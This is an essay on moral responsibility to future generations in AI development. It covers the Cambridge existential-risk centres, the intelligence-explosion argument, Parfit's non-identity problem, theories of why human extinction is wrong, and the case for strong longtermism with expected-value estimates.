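# Responsibility to future generations in the development of AI, and the university centres founded to manage existential technological risk

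## What does responsibility to future generations mean where AI is concerned?

Responsibility to future generations is the idea that people alive now should take care over how their choices affect the people who live after them. The idea is familiar from arguments about public debt, nuclear waste and the climate. In artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to the people who build, fund and regulate machines that could match or outdo human thinking. It also relies on the disputed claim that such machines could determine how long humanity lasts or what sort of life it leads. Two research centres at the University of Cambridge exist largely because a few people took that claim seriously.

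One of them was the philosopher Huw Price. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), his newspaper essay on how he came to the subject, ends by comparing humanity to the passengers of a fast vehicle crossing hazardous ground that nobody aboard knows. A "very large and poorly organized committee" steers, and all the children are in the back. Price counted himself among the "thrill-seeking grandparents", who may have little to lose, and asked whether they shouldn't at least encourage the kids to buckle up. The seat-belt comparison came from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer on the team that made Skype. Wearing a belt makes sense even when a crash is unlikely, and even though, as Price admitted, belts occasionally make things worse.

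The rest of the subject depends on three questions. Do people alive today owe future generations anything? If so, how carefully must they develop AI, given that future generations may also want its benefits? And who among the living is responsible for making sure that care is taken, when they are so badly organised?

By the time of the essay, Price was already setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he founded at Cambridge in 2012 with Tallinn and the cosmologist Martin Rees. Its researchers study threats to humanity as a whole, especially those from powerful new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) followed in 2016 as an offshoot of CSER, with Price as its academic director. Its researchers study how people can benefit from AI as well as how they can avoid its harms. According to the ANU School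 of Philosophy's *Philosophy, AI, and our Responsibility to the Future* (2018), the notice for a lecture Price gave in Canberra, both centres aim to avoid the pitfalls of technological success and make the best of this century's opportunities.

Price used another comparison to explain the second aim when the journalist Richard Sergay interviewed him in about 2017. The designer of a self-driving car knows that it should get safely and efficiently from A to B. People want AI in general to be safe too, but Price thought they had "very little idea of what the possible destinations are". Responsibility therefore includes working out where AI could lead, as well as avoiding disaster.

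### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

In his essay, Price defined existential risks, "roughly", as catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the term more broadly, as a risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. CSER came to use a definition very close to Bostrom's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, told Sergay that an existential risk is one that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing".

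An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition but not by Price's, which covers only risks from human technology. Price deliberately excluded natural hazards because scientists had studied them comparatively well and he thought them arguably minor next to technological ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that natural hazards on this scale are rare. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck some 65 million years ago, and a volcanic eruption came close to wiping out the human species about 70,000 years ago. Dangers this rare change little from one century to the next, even as human technology changes a great deal.

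The two definitions also correspond to two senses of "responsibility". Price's definition involves fault, because it holds people responsible for the effects of something they made. But people can also be responsible for dangers they had no part in creating. A government that had the rockets to deflect an asteroid but didn't use them would bear some responsibility for the damage.

Bostrom's definition also covers disasters that leave people alive. Suppose a regime used AI to watch everybody so closely that nobody could ever overthrow it. Humanity would survive, perhaps in large numbers, but most of what it might have become would be permanently out of reach. Writers on the subject use the term "lock-in" for when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change. When Sergay asked Price for a definition, Price included anything that set people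 "back to the dark ages". But a collapse from which people rebuilt over a thousand years, though horrific, would not be existential in Bostrom's sense, because the loss would not be permanent. Bostrom's definition is more useful for questions about posterity because it is limited to losses that later generations could never make good.

A global catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of severe worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) applies the term to anything that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale", as wars and plagues have done more than once. Price's example was a pandemic that somebody starts "by error or by terror", a phrase he borrowed from Rees. Such a pandemic might kill millions without threatening civilisation or the species. For an existential risk from synthetic biology, he had to imagine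 something worse, such as a virus that attacked every species of grass, including wheat, rice and maize.

Price didn't want CSER's researchers to worry in their daily work about the boundary between extinction and catastrophes from which people recover, because a sharp line would cut across their interests and divide the research community he was trying to build. That seems a sensible way to run a centre. The boundary matters more in the moral argument, because only extinction would leave no later generations.

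### General AI and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Sergay the example of Deep Blue, a computer that could beat a grandmaster at chess but could not play checkers or make a cup of tea. For a general system, he imagined a Mars rover that its makers could tell to look for something interesting, and that would then form and test its own hypotheses.

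He was speaking in about 2017, when most AI in use was narrow, and his picture of the field is now out of date. By late 2026 a single commercial language model can write software, translate a contract and solve hard mathematical problems, so a chess computer is no longer a typical example of AI. Price didn't think everything depended on whether one machine ever had the full range of abilities. Many specialist machines, each as good as people at its own job, would also take over much of what only humans and other animals used to do.

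The idea that makes AGI look like a turning point for all later generations is older than either centre. I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered an ultraintelligent machine, one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

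That conclusion was conditional on the machine being "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, but quotations often drop the condition. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper keep it when they quote the sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Most of the later worry about AI is about whether the condition will be met by default, and what to do if it won't be.

The most careful restatement of the argument comes from another philosopher. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises:

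1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise carries the rider "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, and Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His time limits are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. (Good had expected his machine by 2000.)

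Good's reasoning is meant to support the third premise, but it needs two assumptions he didn't supply. The first is that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, which Chalmers assumes openly and provisionally. The second is that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine beats its human designers by 10 points on some scale, the next beats the first by 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good said, but no machine is ever 20 points better than the original human designers.

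Speed could matter as well. Chalmers describes a case where machine designers double their own speed every two years of their working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes half a year. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + … comes to 4, an endless series of generations would fit into four years. Physics rules out an endless series, but it doesn't obviously rule out machines far above the human level.

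Chalmers's list of defeaters may be the most important part of this discussion for responsibility, because two of the three, disinclination and active prevention, are things people can choose. People would not be responsible for an intelligence explosion if they had no control over whether it happened.

### Putting odds and values together

Good wrote in the first sentence of his abstract that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, according to his assistant, he suspected that it would lead to human extinction instead. He also jokingly estimated its value. In the version Price gave Sergay, somebody had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion, and Good reckoned that the machine must be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain".

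Expected value is the standard tool for choices that could prove either good or bad on balance. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a toy example with invented numbers, building a machine has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 units and a 10% chance of ending in disaster, while not building it is worth zero. The disaster is worth −500 units if only people now alive count, and −2,000 if the lives that later generations would have had count too.

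- Present people only: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −500) = 90 − 50 = +40
- Later generations as well: (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −2,000) = 90 − 200 = −110

The two lines use the same machine and the same odds but lead to opposite advice. A fairer calculation would also count later generations' share of the benefit, which could make the result positive again. With a benefit of 350 units instead of 100, the second line comes out at +115. Giving weight to future people therefore doesn't by itself make a case for caution. It increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, and the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

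### Which people, and what kind of responsibility

"Future generations" here means people who will live after everyone now alive has died. Price's children in the back of the vehicle are not future generations in this sense, because they already exist. Price also asks readers whether they would bet their grandchildren's lives, and any grandchildren already born are not future generations either. Hardly anyone doubts that adults have duties to living children, so the image of the vehicle gets much of its force from the easiest case.

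CSER's founders looked somewhat further ahead. In the University of Cambridge's article on the proposed centre, Price mentioned that the university had recently turned 800, and said the aim was to "reduce the risk that we might not be around to celebrate its millennium", which is about two centuries away. That period includes people whom nobody alive today will meet, but who will probably live with laws, cities and universities that have recognisably developed from today's.

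Nobody can say what people thousands of years from now will want or what their institutions will look like, and most effects of what anyone does now will have faded long before then. But present actions can determine whether those people exist at all, and might lock in the conditions they live under. If AI could do either, decisions about it would be among the few present choices that affect the very distant future. However, someone who cares only about their own grandchildren also has plenty of reason to worry about AI, if the danger falls within those grandchildren's lifetimes. Anyone who argues from the far future has to show what it adds to that reason.

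The kind of responsibility also matters. Some duties are owed to a particular person, who is wronged if they aren't met, as a lender is when a borrower doesn't repay a loan. In other cases, a person has a reason to make things better but doesn't owe this to anyone in particular. Someone with a bare hillside and a bag of acorns has a reason, perhaps a strong one, to plant a wood, but wrongs no particular person by leaving the hill bare.

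AI could raise either kind. Suppose a company releases a system with a hidden flaw that poisons a city's water in 2150. The people who fall ill seem to have a complaint against engineers who died long before. Now suppose the system kills everybody next year instead. It wrongs everyone then alive, about as badly as anything could. But the people who would have lived in 2150 never exist, so it is hard to see how any of them could have a complaint. Perhaps the loss of their lives is bad only in the way the bare hillside is, because the world would have been better with them in it. Lock-in is more like the poisoned water, because the people who have to live under the regime would exist and could have a complaint.

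The difference affects how much anyone can demand. People usually think a debt must be repaid even when the money would do somewhat more good elsewhere, whereas a reason to improve the world has to be weighed against every other way of improving it. If, apart from the interests of people now alive, the only reason to prevent human extinction is that doing so would improve the world, then AI safety work has to be compared with malaria nets and schools by how much good it does.

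## Can people who do not yet exist be owed anything?

Most duties, like the duty to repay a loan, hold between people who can deal with each other. People born in 2300 can't help or hurt anyone alive today, nobody can ask for their consent, and by the time they can complain, everyone responsible will be dead.

None of these gaps rules out a duty by itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons*, imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If morality covers only people who can harm and benefit each other, the wound doesn't matter, since the child could never have harmed or benefited Parfit. He assumed that this was wrong, and few readers will disagree. A lack of consent isn't decisive either. A surgeon who saves an unconscious patient from blindness with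 an operation that leaves a facial scar does nothing wrong, although the patient never agreed to it. And the child in the wood does have a complaint, even if whoever left the glass has died.

But the complaint relies on the fact that the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt if Parfit had buried the glass safely. For many choices that affect the distant future, including most of the large choices about AI, the people harmed would not have existed if we had chosen differently.

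### The non-identity problem

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit compared two ways of causing a disaster. In one, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks and kills or injures thousands of people. In the other, a community must choose between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but the Risky Policy brings a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime and some danger afterwards. The community chooses the Risky Policy, and two centuries later a similar catastrophe kills or injures thousands.

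It is natural to think that both choices are wrong for the same reason, namely that they are worse for the people who get hurt. Parfit's argument that this can't be right has five steps:

1. Who a person is depends in fact on when their parents conceived them. A child conceived a month earlier or later would have grown from different cells, and would have been someone else.
2. A policy that affects how a whole community lives also affects whom people marry and when they conceive. The British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, and Parfit thought this alone had changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.
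3. These effects spread with every generation. After two centuries, nobody is alive who would have been born whichever policy the community had chosen.
4. The victims of the catastrophe have lives that are, taken as a whole, well worth living.
5. If the community had chosen the Safe Policy, those victims would never have existed. So the Risky Policy is not worse for them.

The technician can't use this defence, because Parfit could plausibly assume that the same people would be born whether or not anyone checked the tank. (Readers who doubt the third step might ask themselves whether they would exist if nobody had invented railways.)

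On a person-affecting view, an act is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever is chosen. The Risky Policy isn't worse for any such person, so on this view the community has no reason to avoid it for the sake of later generations. Parfit found this conclusion very hard to believe. He called the task of explaining what the objection to such a choice could be the "non-identity problem".

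Comparing the community to a drunk driver doesn't solve the problem, because the driver doesn't know how things will turn out. Suppose the driver hits someone who loses a leg, and a year later the missing leg keeps the victim out of a war in which he would have died. The driver still deserves blame, even though the injury saved the victim's life. But people who have understood the argument about identity know in advance that the Risky Policy won't be worse for anyone it hurts.

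Deciding whether or when to release a powerful AI system is much more like choosing an energy policy than like checking a tank, because it affects what work people do, where they move and whom they meet across much of the world. Suppose a flawed AI system poisons people in 2150. If the flaw was one skipped test on software that was going to run the city's water supply anyway, they are probably in the same position as the technician's victims and can complain in the ordinary way. But if they complain that the world adopted AI too fast, hardly any of them would have been born had it gone more slowly. The same is true of people who grow up under a regime that AI has made permanent. They would not exist without the events that set it up, so its founders have not made them worse off unless their lives are so bad that never living would have been better.

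The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes how a responsible environmental choice very probably brings a different and better-off set of people into existence. Caution about AI likewise mostly changes who will exist in the far future, rather than saving particular people from a bad fate. Anyone who still thinks caution is right for the sake of later generations has to give another reason.

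Parfit's concern for the future didn't weaken at all when he noticed the problem, and he thought the objection to the Risky Policy was probably as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. If readers felt differently, he wouldn't want them to conclude that remote effects matter less, and he admitted that he would be "tempted to suppress the argument".

### Leaving later people a worse world

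Parfit's solution was to explain the wrong without identifying a victim. He described a 14-year-old girl who has a child now and gives him a poor start in life, although she could have waited and given a different child a better start. A second 14-year-old also has a child now, but an illness will soon make her sterile, so she could not have waited. Both children get the same poor start and have lives worth living, but only the first girl seems open to criticism. Because the effects on the two children are identical, the difference must lie in what else each girl could have done.

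Parfit therefore proposed a principle he called Q, which states that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. Q is impersonal because it compares the quality of lives regardless of whose they are. Parfit applied it to a case he called Depletion, in which a community uses up resources, making life slightly better for two centuries but much worse for many centuries after that. Under Q, Depletion is the worse choice even though it is worse for nobody.

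Parfit also tried to show that the absence of a victim makes no moral difference. In his example, a government can fund only one of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and cure it. The other would test women before they conceive for a condition that causes the same disability and can't be treated, but disappears within two months, so the women need only wait. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. The children disabled because the pregnancy tests were cancelled could have been cured, whereas those disabled because the other tests were cancelled could never have existed without the disability. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, though he knew some people who didn't.

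Parfit pointed out that Q applies only when the number of people stays the same, and choices large enough to affect everyone's identity will usually affect the number too. The obvious extension is to add up everybody's welfare and prefer the larger total, but this leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. For example, ten billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 units each, have a total of 1,000 billion units, while two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at 1 unit each, have 2,000 billion. The repugnant conclusion is the main reason many philosophers distrust impersonal principles. Parfit gave the name "Theory X" to the principle that would handle different numbers properly, and did not claim to have found it.

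Rights seem a more familiar basis for these obligations. People who will live in 2300 have no rights yet, but they will have them once they exist, and an act now can violate those rights later, as the broken glass violates the child's. In a case like Depletion, though, nobody could have respected the right without preventing its holder from existing. Parfit considered the reply that it is wrong to create people with rights that nobody can fulfil. He answered with the story of a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when she had him, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and thought it outrageous to suggest he should never have been born. If someone told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start, he could answer that he waived that right.

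Not everyone would waive such a right, and Parfit accepted that rights might provide some objection where later people end up badly off. They provide none if later people are merely less well off than others might have been. In one version of Depletion, life after two centuries is still much better than it is now, and Parfit thought no plausible theory gave people a right to something better still. So rights seem to guarantee only a minimum. Someone born into a permanent AI-run police state could reasonably insist on a right to political freedom, even though they would not have existed in a free world, but a person born in 2300 into a comfortable world that could have been magnificent has no similar claim to a better one.

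In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which rules people would agree on if they didn't know their place in society, including which generation they belonged to. He argued that they would want each generation to save something, since they might live late and otherwise inherit nothing, but not to make severe sacrifices, since they might live early, when everyone is poor. Under what he called the just savings principle, each generation should keep just institutions going, pass on what it has gained in knowledge and culture, and add some capital until those institutions are secure. After that, generations no longer need to add to the savings.

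In Rawls's first version, the people making the agreement were all alive at the same time, though they didn't know when. They could therefore vote to save nothing, since their vote couldn't change what earlier generations had saved. He first fixed this problem by assuming that they cared about their descendants, and later by asking them to choose the rule they would want every earlier generation to have followed. The revised principle clearly applies to AI. It forbids a generation from leaving its successors a society in which just institutions can no longer work, though it doesn't require making them as rich as possible. But the principle only governs what one generation leaves to the next, so it doesn't require any generation to have successors.

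Contractualists have tried harder to keep the idea of a victim. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) note two restrictions he placed on the reasons for rejecting a principle. Only individuals can object, and they can't do so on the ground that the world as a whole would contain less value. The people in Depletion therefore seem to have no grounds for objecting, since no alternative would have been better for them.

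*Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), by Rahul Kumar, gets round this by separating wronging people from making them worse off. A man who drives drunk past a school and happens to hit nobody has still treated the children as if they didn't matter. Kumar thought that people must be able to justify their conduct to whoever ends up in a certain position, such as living near the waste tank in two centuries' time. That person can object to the disregard, even if more considerate behaviour would have put someone else there. On this account an AI company couldn't excuse its carelessness by pointing out that its victims would not otherwise have been born. That is probably closer to ordinary moral judgement than Q is. The weakness of Kumar's account, which the man who wrote to *The Times* exposed, is that it's odd to complain about conduct when you wouldn't want it to have been different.

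CSER's researchers have also worked on these questions. *Existential Risk*, the case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, cites one article for the centre's work on "our obligations to future generations", Beard's *What Is Unfair about Unequal Brute Luck?* (2019). The article has a narrower subject, the children of unequal parents. Luck egalitarians think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Beard imagines two couples who start out equal. The Prudents work hard and save, the Imprudents don't, and a luck egalitarian doesn't object to the resulting gap between them. Then each couple has a child, and the Imprudents' child has a worse start through no fault or choice of their own.

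Moving money from the Prudents to the Imprudents would spare the Imprudents' child a poor childhood, but it would also give the Imprudents more than they earned through their choices. Making the luckier child compensate the other once both are adults would avoid that, but later payments may not repair the damage done by childhood poverty. Beard prefers to treat the unequal luck itself as unfair, rather than its effects on who ends up with what. On this view, governments should prevent unequal luck where they can, by redistributing between the parents, and compensate people only where prevention fails. Beard told CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, that the idea had come very quickly in a seminar, and that several journals had rejected the paper as too insubstantial.

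The puzzle offers little help with people who will live centuries from now, because both children exist whichever way the money goes, so the non-identity problem never arises, and both live alongside the people who would have to pay. Extending the view to later generations is also contentious. The political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *Luck egalitarianism and non-overlapping generations*, argues that it should cover only people who are alive at the same time. Schmidt (2024), in *Egalitarianism across Generations*, finds that the broader belief that equal distributions are valuable has counterintuitive implications across generations. If inequality between generations were bad in itself, it would be in one way bad that people today live longer than people did in 1300.

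### Having no later people at all

In all the cases so far, somebody lives in the future and has a worse life than somebody might have had. Human extinction is different because nobody would be alive to have a worse life. People often describe preventing either one as "protecting future generations", but a person can care a great deal about preventing one and not the other.

Jan Narveson gave the classic argument that we don't owe it to possible people to create them. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), he argued that duties to promote happiness are duties to people, and he later summarised his view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a couple who could have a happy child but don't want one aren't wronging that child, and it's not clear that a decision by all of humanity to stop having children would differ except in scale.

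Most people also accept the other half of the pattern, that there is a strong reason not to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. Johann Frick defends Narveson's kind of neutrality in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), citing in support this "procreation asymmetry" and John Broome's example about road safety. A safer junction saves a few people, who go on to have children, grandchildren and so on without any clear end. If the happiness of all those extra people counted, it would far outweigh the value of the lives saved, yet road planners don't take it into account.

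Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that the example shows much. Planners ignore miserable descendants as well as happy ones, which neutrality about happy lives does not justify. They more likely ignore descendants because nobody knows how those lives will go. Beard and Kaczmarek also raise a worse problem for neutrality. Suppose that a future generation of 10 billion contains 10 million people whose lives are wretched, and that everyone else is happy. If wretched lives count against that future and happy lives count for nothing, it would be better if none of the 10 billion were born. Parfit called a result of this kind the absurd conclusion. This form of neutrality favours extinction, although neutrality about future people was supposed to leave that question open.

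Counting happy lives as good avoids that, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion and to another odd result. In a paper whose abstract was published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton observes that a big enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Yet losing a utopian future to extinction seems terrible, while losing a dystopian one does not seem terrible at all. The central question of longtermism is how much the size of the future should matter, but Clifton's point suggests that people care about more than total happiness.

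Contractualists, who don't add up totals at all, reach a strikingly modest conclusion about extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four things that might make it wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would bring pain or death to people who already exist.
- It would cause them psychological trauma.

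She thinks a contractualist can use only the last two. People who never exist occupy no position from which to object, so Kumar's device doesn't help them. Objecting to the loss of civilisation means objecting on behalf of the world, and Scanlon excludes objections of that kind. So if everyone freely and contentedly chose to have no more children, it's hard to see whom they would wrong.

Beard and Kaczmarek, both then at CSER, reply that she has taken "interests" to mean only an interest in avoiding burdens, when people also have an interest in benefits. They rely on a paper by Parfit, published in 2017 after his death, in which he argued that a good life can be good *for* the person who lives it without being *better* for that person than never existing. If that's right, people who would have been glad to live have something at stake when others decide whether they will. Beard and Kaczmarek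 compare this with lives that would be nothing but misery. Hardly anyone denies that creating such a life can wrong the person who lives it, so a harm can't be dismissed merely because it comes through existence.

An obvious objection is that this argument proves too much. Almost everything anyone does prevents some possible person from existing, and if each of them had a full claim to be born, people could hardly do anything without wronging someone. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to exist differ in kind from the claims of people who exist anyway, and may weigh less. They don't say how much less, and they admit that their argument doesn't force an unwilling contractualist to agree. I think they do show that a contractualist can care about the unborn without contradiction.

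Hans Jonas thought it was a mistake to base this responsibility on the claims of future people. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that older systems of ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human power didn't reach much further. Modern technology can end human life or disfigure it, so he thought people need a new rule, to act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth. Jonas agreed that people who don't exist have no right to be born, but he saw a duty to ensure that human beings continue to exist, since only they can take responsibility for anything. He also held that nobody may risk the existence of humanity, though individuals may risk their own lives.

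Jonas's model for this was a newborn baby, whose helplessness seemed to him to show directly that someone ought to look after it. But a future generation, unlike a baby, doesn't exist yet, so Jonas relied on a theory that nature contains purposes and that it is good in itself for beings with purposes to exist. Readers who don't accept this theory may like his rule, but he gives them no argument for it. He conceded that the rule was hard to justify, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion.

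Samuel Scheffler starts from the lives of people alive now. A reviewer of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books retells the thought experiment from Scheffler's 2012 lectures, in which either a supernova is certain to destroy the Earth in a hundred years or everyone becomes infertile. Nobody alive need die any sooner, but Scheffler thought people would find the prospect profoundly depressing, because much of what they do makes sense only as part of something that continues. Looking for a cure for cancer or trying to make institutions more just would have less point, while friendship, games and sensual pleasures would keep more of their value.

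In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler built this into a broader case. He argued that people have reasons of love and self-interest to want humanity to go on, and further reasons that come from valuing particular things and wanting them to last. He also saw a sort of reciprocity, since later people depend on those alive now for their existence, and people alive now depend on later ones for the point of much that they do. Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, had already answered Parfit with a similar suggestion, that concern for the future could come from a commitment to humanity's shared projects, such as science and the search for a fairer society.

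These reasons are easy to feel, unlike Q, but they don't extend indefinitely into the future. The reviewer cites Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe will end in billions of years. People find this funny, which suggests that they need successors for a good while but not forever. Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks that impartial reasons are likely, in time, to favour ending it, so those generations may face a tragic choice. A more basic limit is that most of Scheffler's reasons would disappear if people stopped caring what came after them.

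Frick avoids that dependence. Like Narveson, he is neutral about extra happy lives, but he thinks that humanity itself has final value, meaning value for its own sake rather than for what it produces. The right response to something with final value is often to preserve it. Someone who loves tigers wants them to continue to exist, without thinking that more tigers would always be better. This explains why extinction could be a great loss even if there's no duty to make the population as large as possible.

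Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that views of this kind inevitably run into conflicts over the value they add. If humanity could survive only in misery, for example, any great value its survival had in itself would count in favour of prolonging the misery. It is also unclear what ought to survive. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers use the word in many ways without agreeing on its meaning. AI makes this a practical difficulty, because someone who values reason and culture might accept machines as heirs, while someone who values the human species would not.

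The table sets each ground against the two cases.

| Ground for the duty | Leaving later people a worse world | Having no later people |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal principles | Objectionable, even if worse for nobody | Objectionable, if extra good lives count as good |
| Rights of future people | Objectionable below some minimum | No objection |
| Rawls's just savings | Objectionable if just institutions can't continue | No objection |
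| Jonas's imperative | Objectionable if life stops being genuinely human | Objectionable |
| Contractualism | Objectionable, if Kumar is right | Disputed, apart from harm to people already alive |
| Scheffler's need for successors | Objectionable where it ruins what people now value | Objectionable, if it would happen soon |
| Frick's value of humanity | Objectionable if it damages what makes humanity valuable | Objectionable |

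The arguments from rights, just savings and Kumar's contractualism are strongest against lock-in. They provide no reason to prevent extinction except those that follow from the deaths of people already alive.

No theory discussed here treats killing everybody alive as acceptable. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On "further-loss views", the loss of everything that might have followed makes extinction worse. Someone who holds an equivalence view can still want AI companies to be extremely careful, for the sake of the eight billion people alive today.

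The two positions differ on gentler forms of extinction. Imagine that AI companions become so agreeable that people gradually stop having children, and the last generation dies old, comfortable and well looked after. Nobody kills anyone or breaks a promise. Finneron-Burns's contractualist would have no objection unless the process caused distress, and neither would Narveson. Jonas and Frick would think that something had gone badly wrong. Scheffler would agree with them if the last generations still wanted what they valued to outlive them.

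## How much should the far future count against the present?

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everybody. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the smaller war. In a world of eight billion, the smaller war would kill more than 7.9 billion people and the larger one only another 80 million. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, the part so far would take up a fraction of a second.

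Anyone who thinks extinction is bad only because of the way it happens will disagree, since they see the larger war as worse only by those last 80 million deaths. For everyone else, how much worse it is depends on how many people might live in the next billion years and how much their lives should count in a decision now.

### The argument for strong longtermism

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) put numbers on Parfit's comparison. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there is room for 10¹⁶ more lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of losing them all by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million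 lives in expectation. If people also settled other galaxies and ran minds on computers, Bostrom's estimate rose to 10⁵² lives.

This led him to a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, because there are other moral aims. Narveson, who was neutral about bringing happy people into existence, would reject this calculation from the start.

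Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its strong form goes further. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define the far future as everything after about a century from now, and they claim that effects on it are the most important feature of many of the choices people face today. Their paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford volume that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, who is one of the view's best-known critics. The argument has four premises:

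1. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
2. People alive now can do things that predictably make that future better, or make it more likely to happen at all.
3. A dollar that someone spends on this does far more expected good than a dollar spent on the best ways of helping people now.
4. When the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and nobody has to do anything seriously wrong, people ought to choose one of the best options.

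For the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill start with an Earth that supports ten billion lives a century for a million years, or 10¹⁴ lives in total. Settling the solar system would allow 10²⁷, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds would allow 10⁴⁵. The large scenarios dominate because they want an expected number of lives rather than a likely one. A 50% chance that there will be nobody only halves the total, but a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies the figure for Earth by about a hundred. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a figure of 10¹⁴ for readers who won't count space or digital minds.

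Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions fade over time, which is the obvious doubt about the second premise. But they think effects don't fade where people can influence which of several very long-lasting states the world settles into. Extinction is one such state. Lock-in is another, and in their example a dictator gets advanced AI first and later hands power to an AI successor that never dies. Because large numbers of people might live under such a regime, the case for preventing it doesn't depend on whether adding happy people makes the world better. Greaves and MacAskill think the case holds despite most disagreements about population ethics.

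To test the third premise, they use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table compares this with their estimates for three ways of protecting the future.

| What $100 buys, in expected lives | If 10²⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
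| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate of the size of the future, only AI safety spending does more good per dollar than bednets, and the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that a billion well-spent dollars would remove at least 1% of that risk. They describe both figures as conservative but say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. So readers who distrust estimates that assume humanity will settle the galaxy have to rely on a guess about what AI safety money can achieve.

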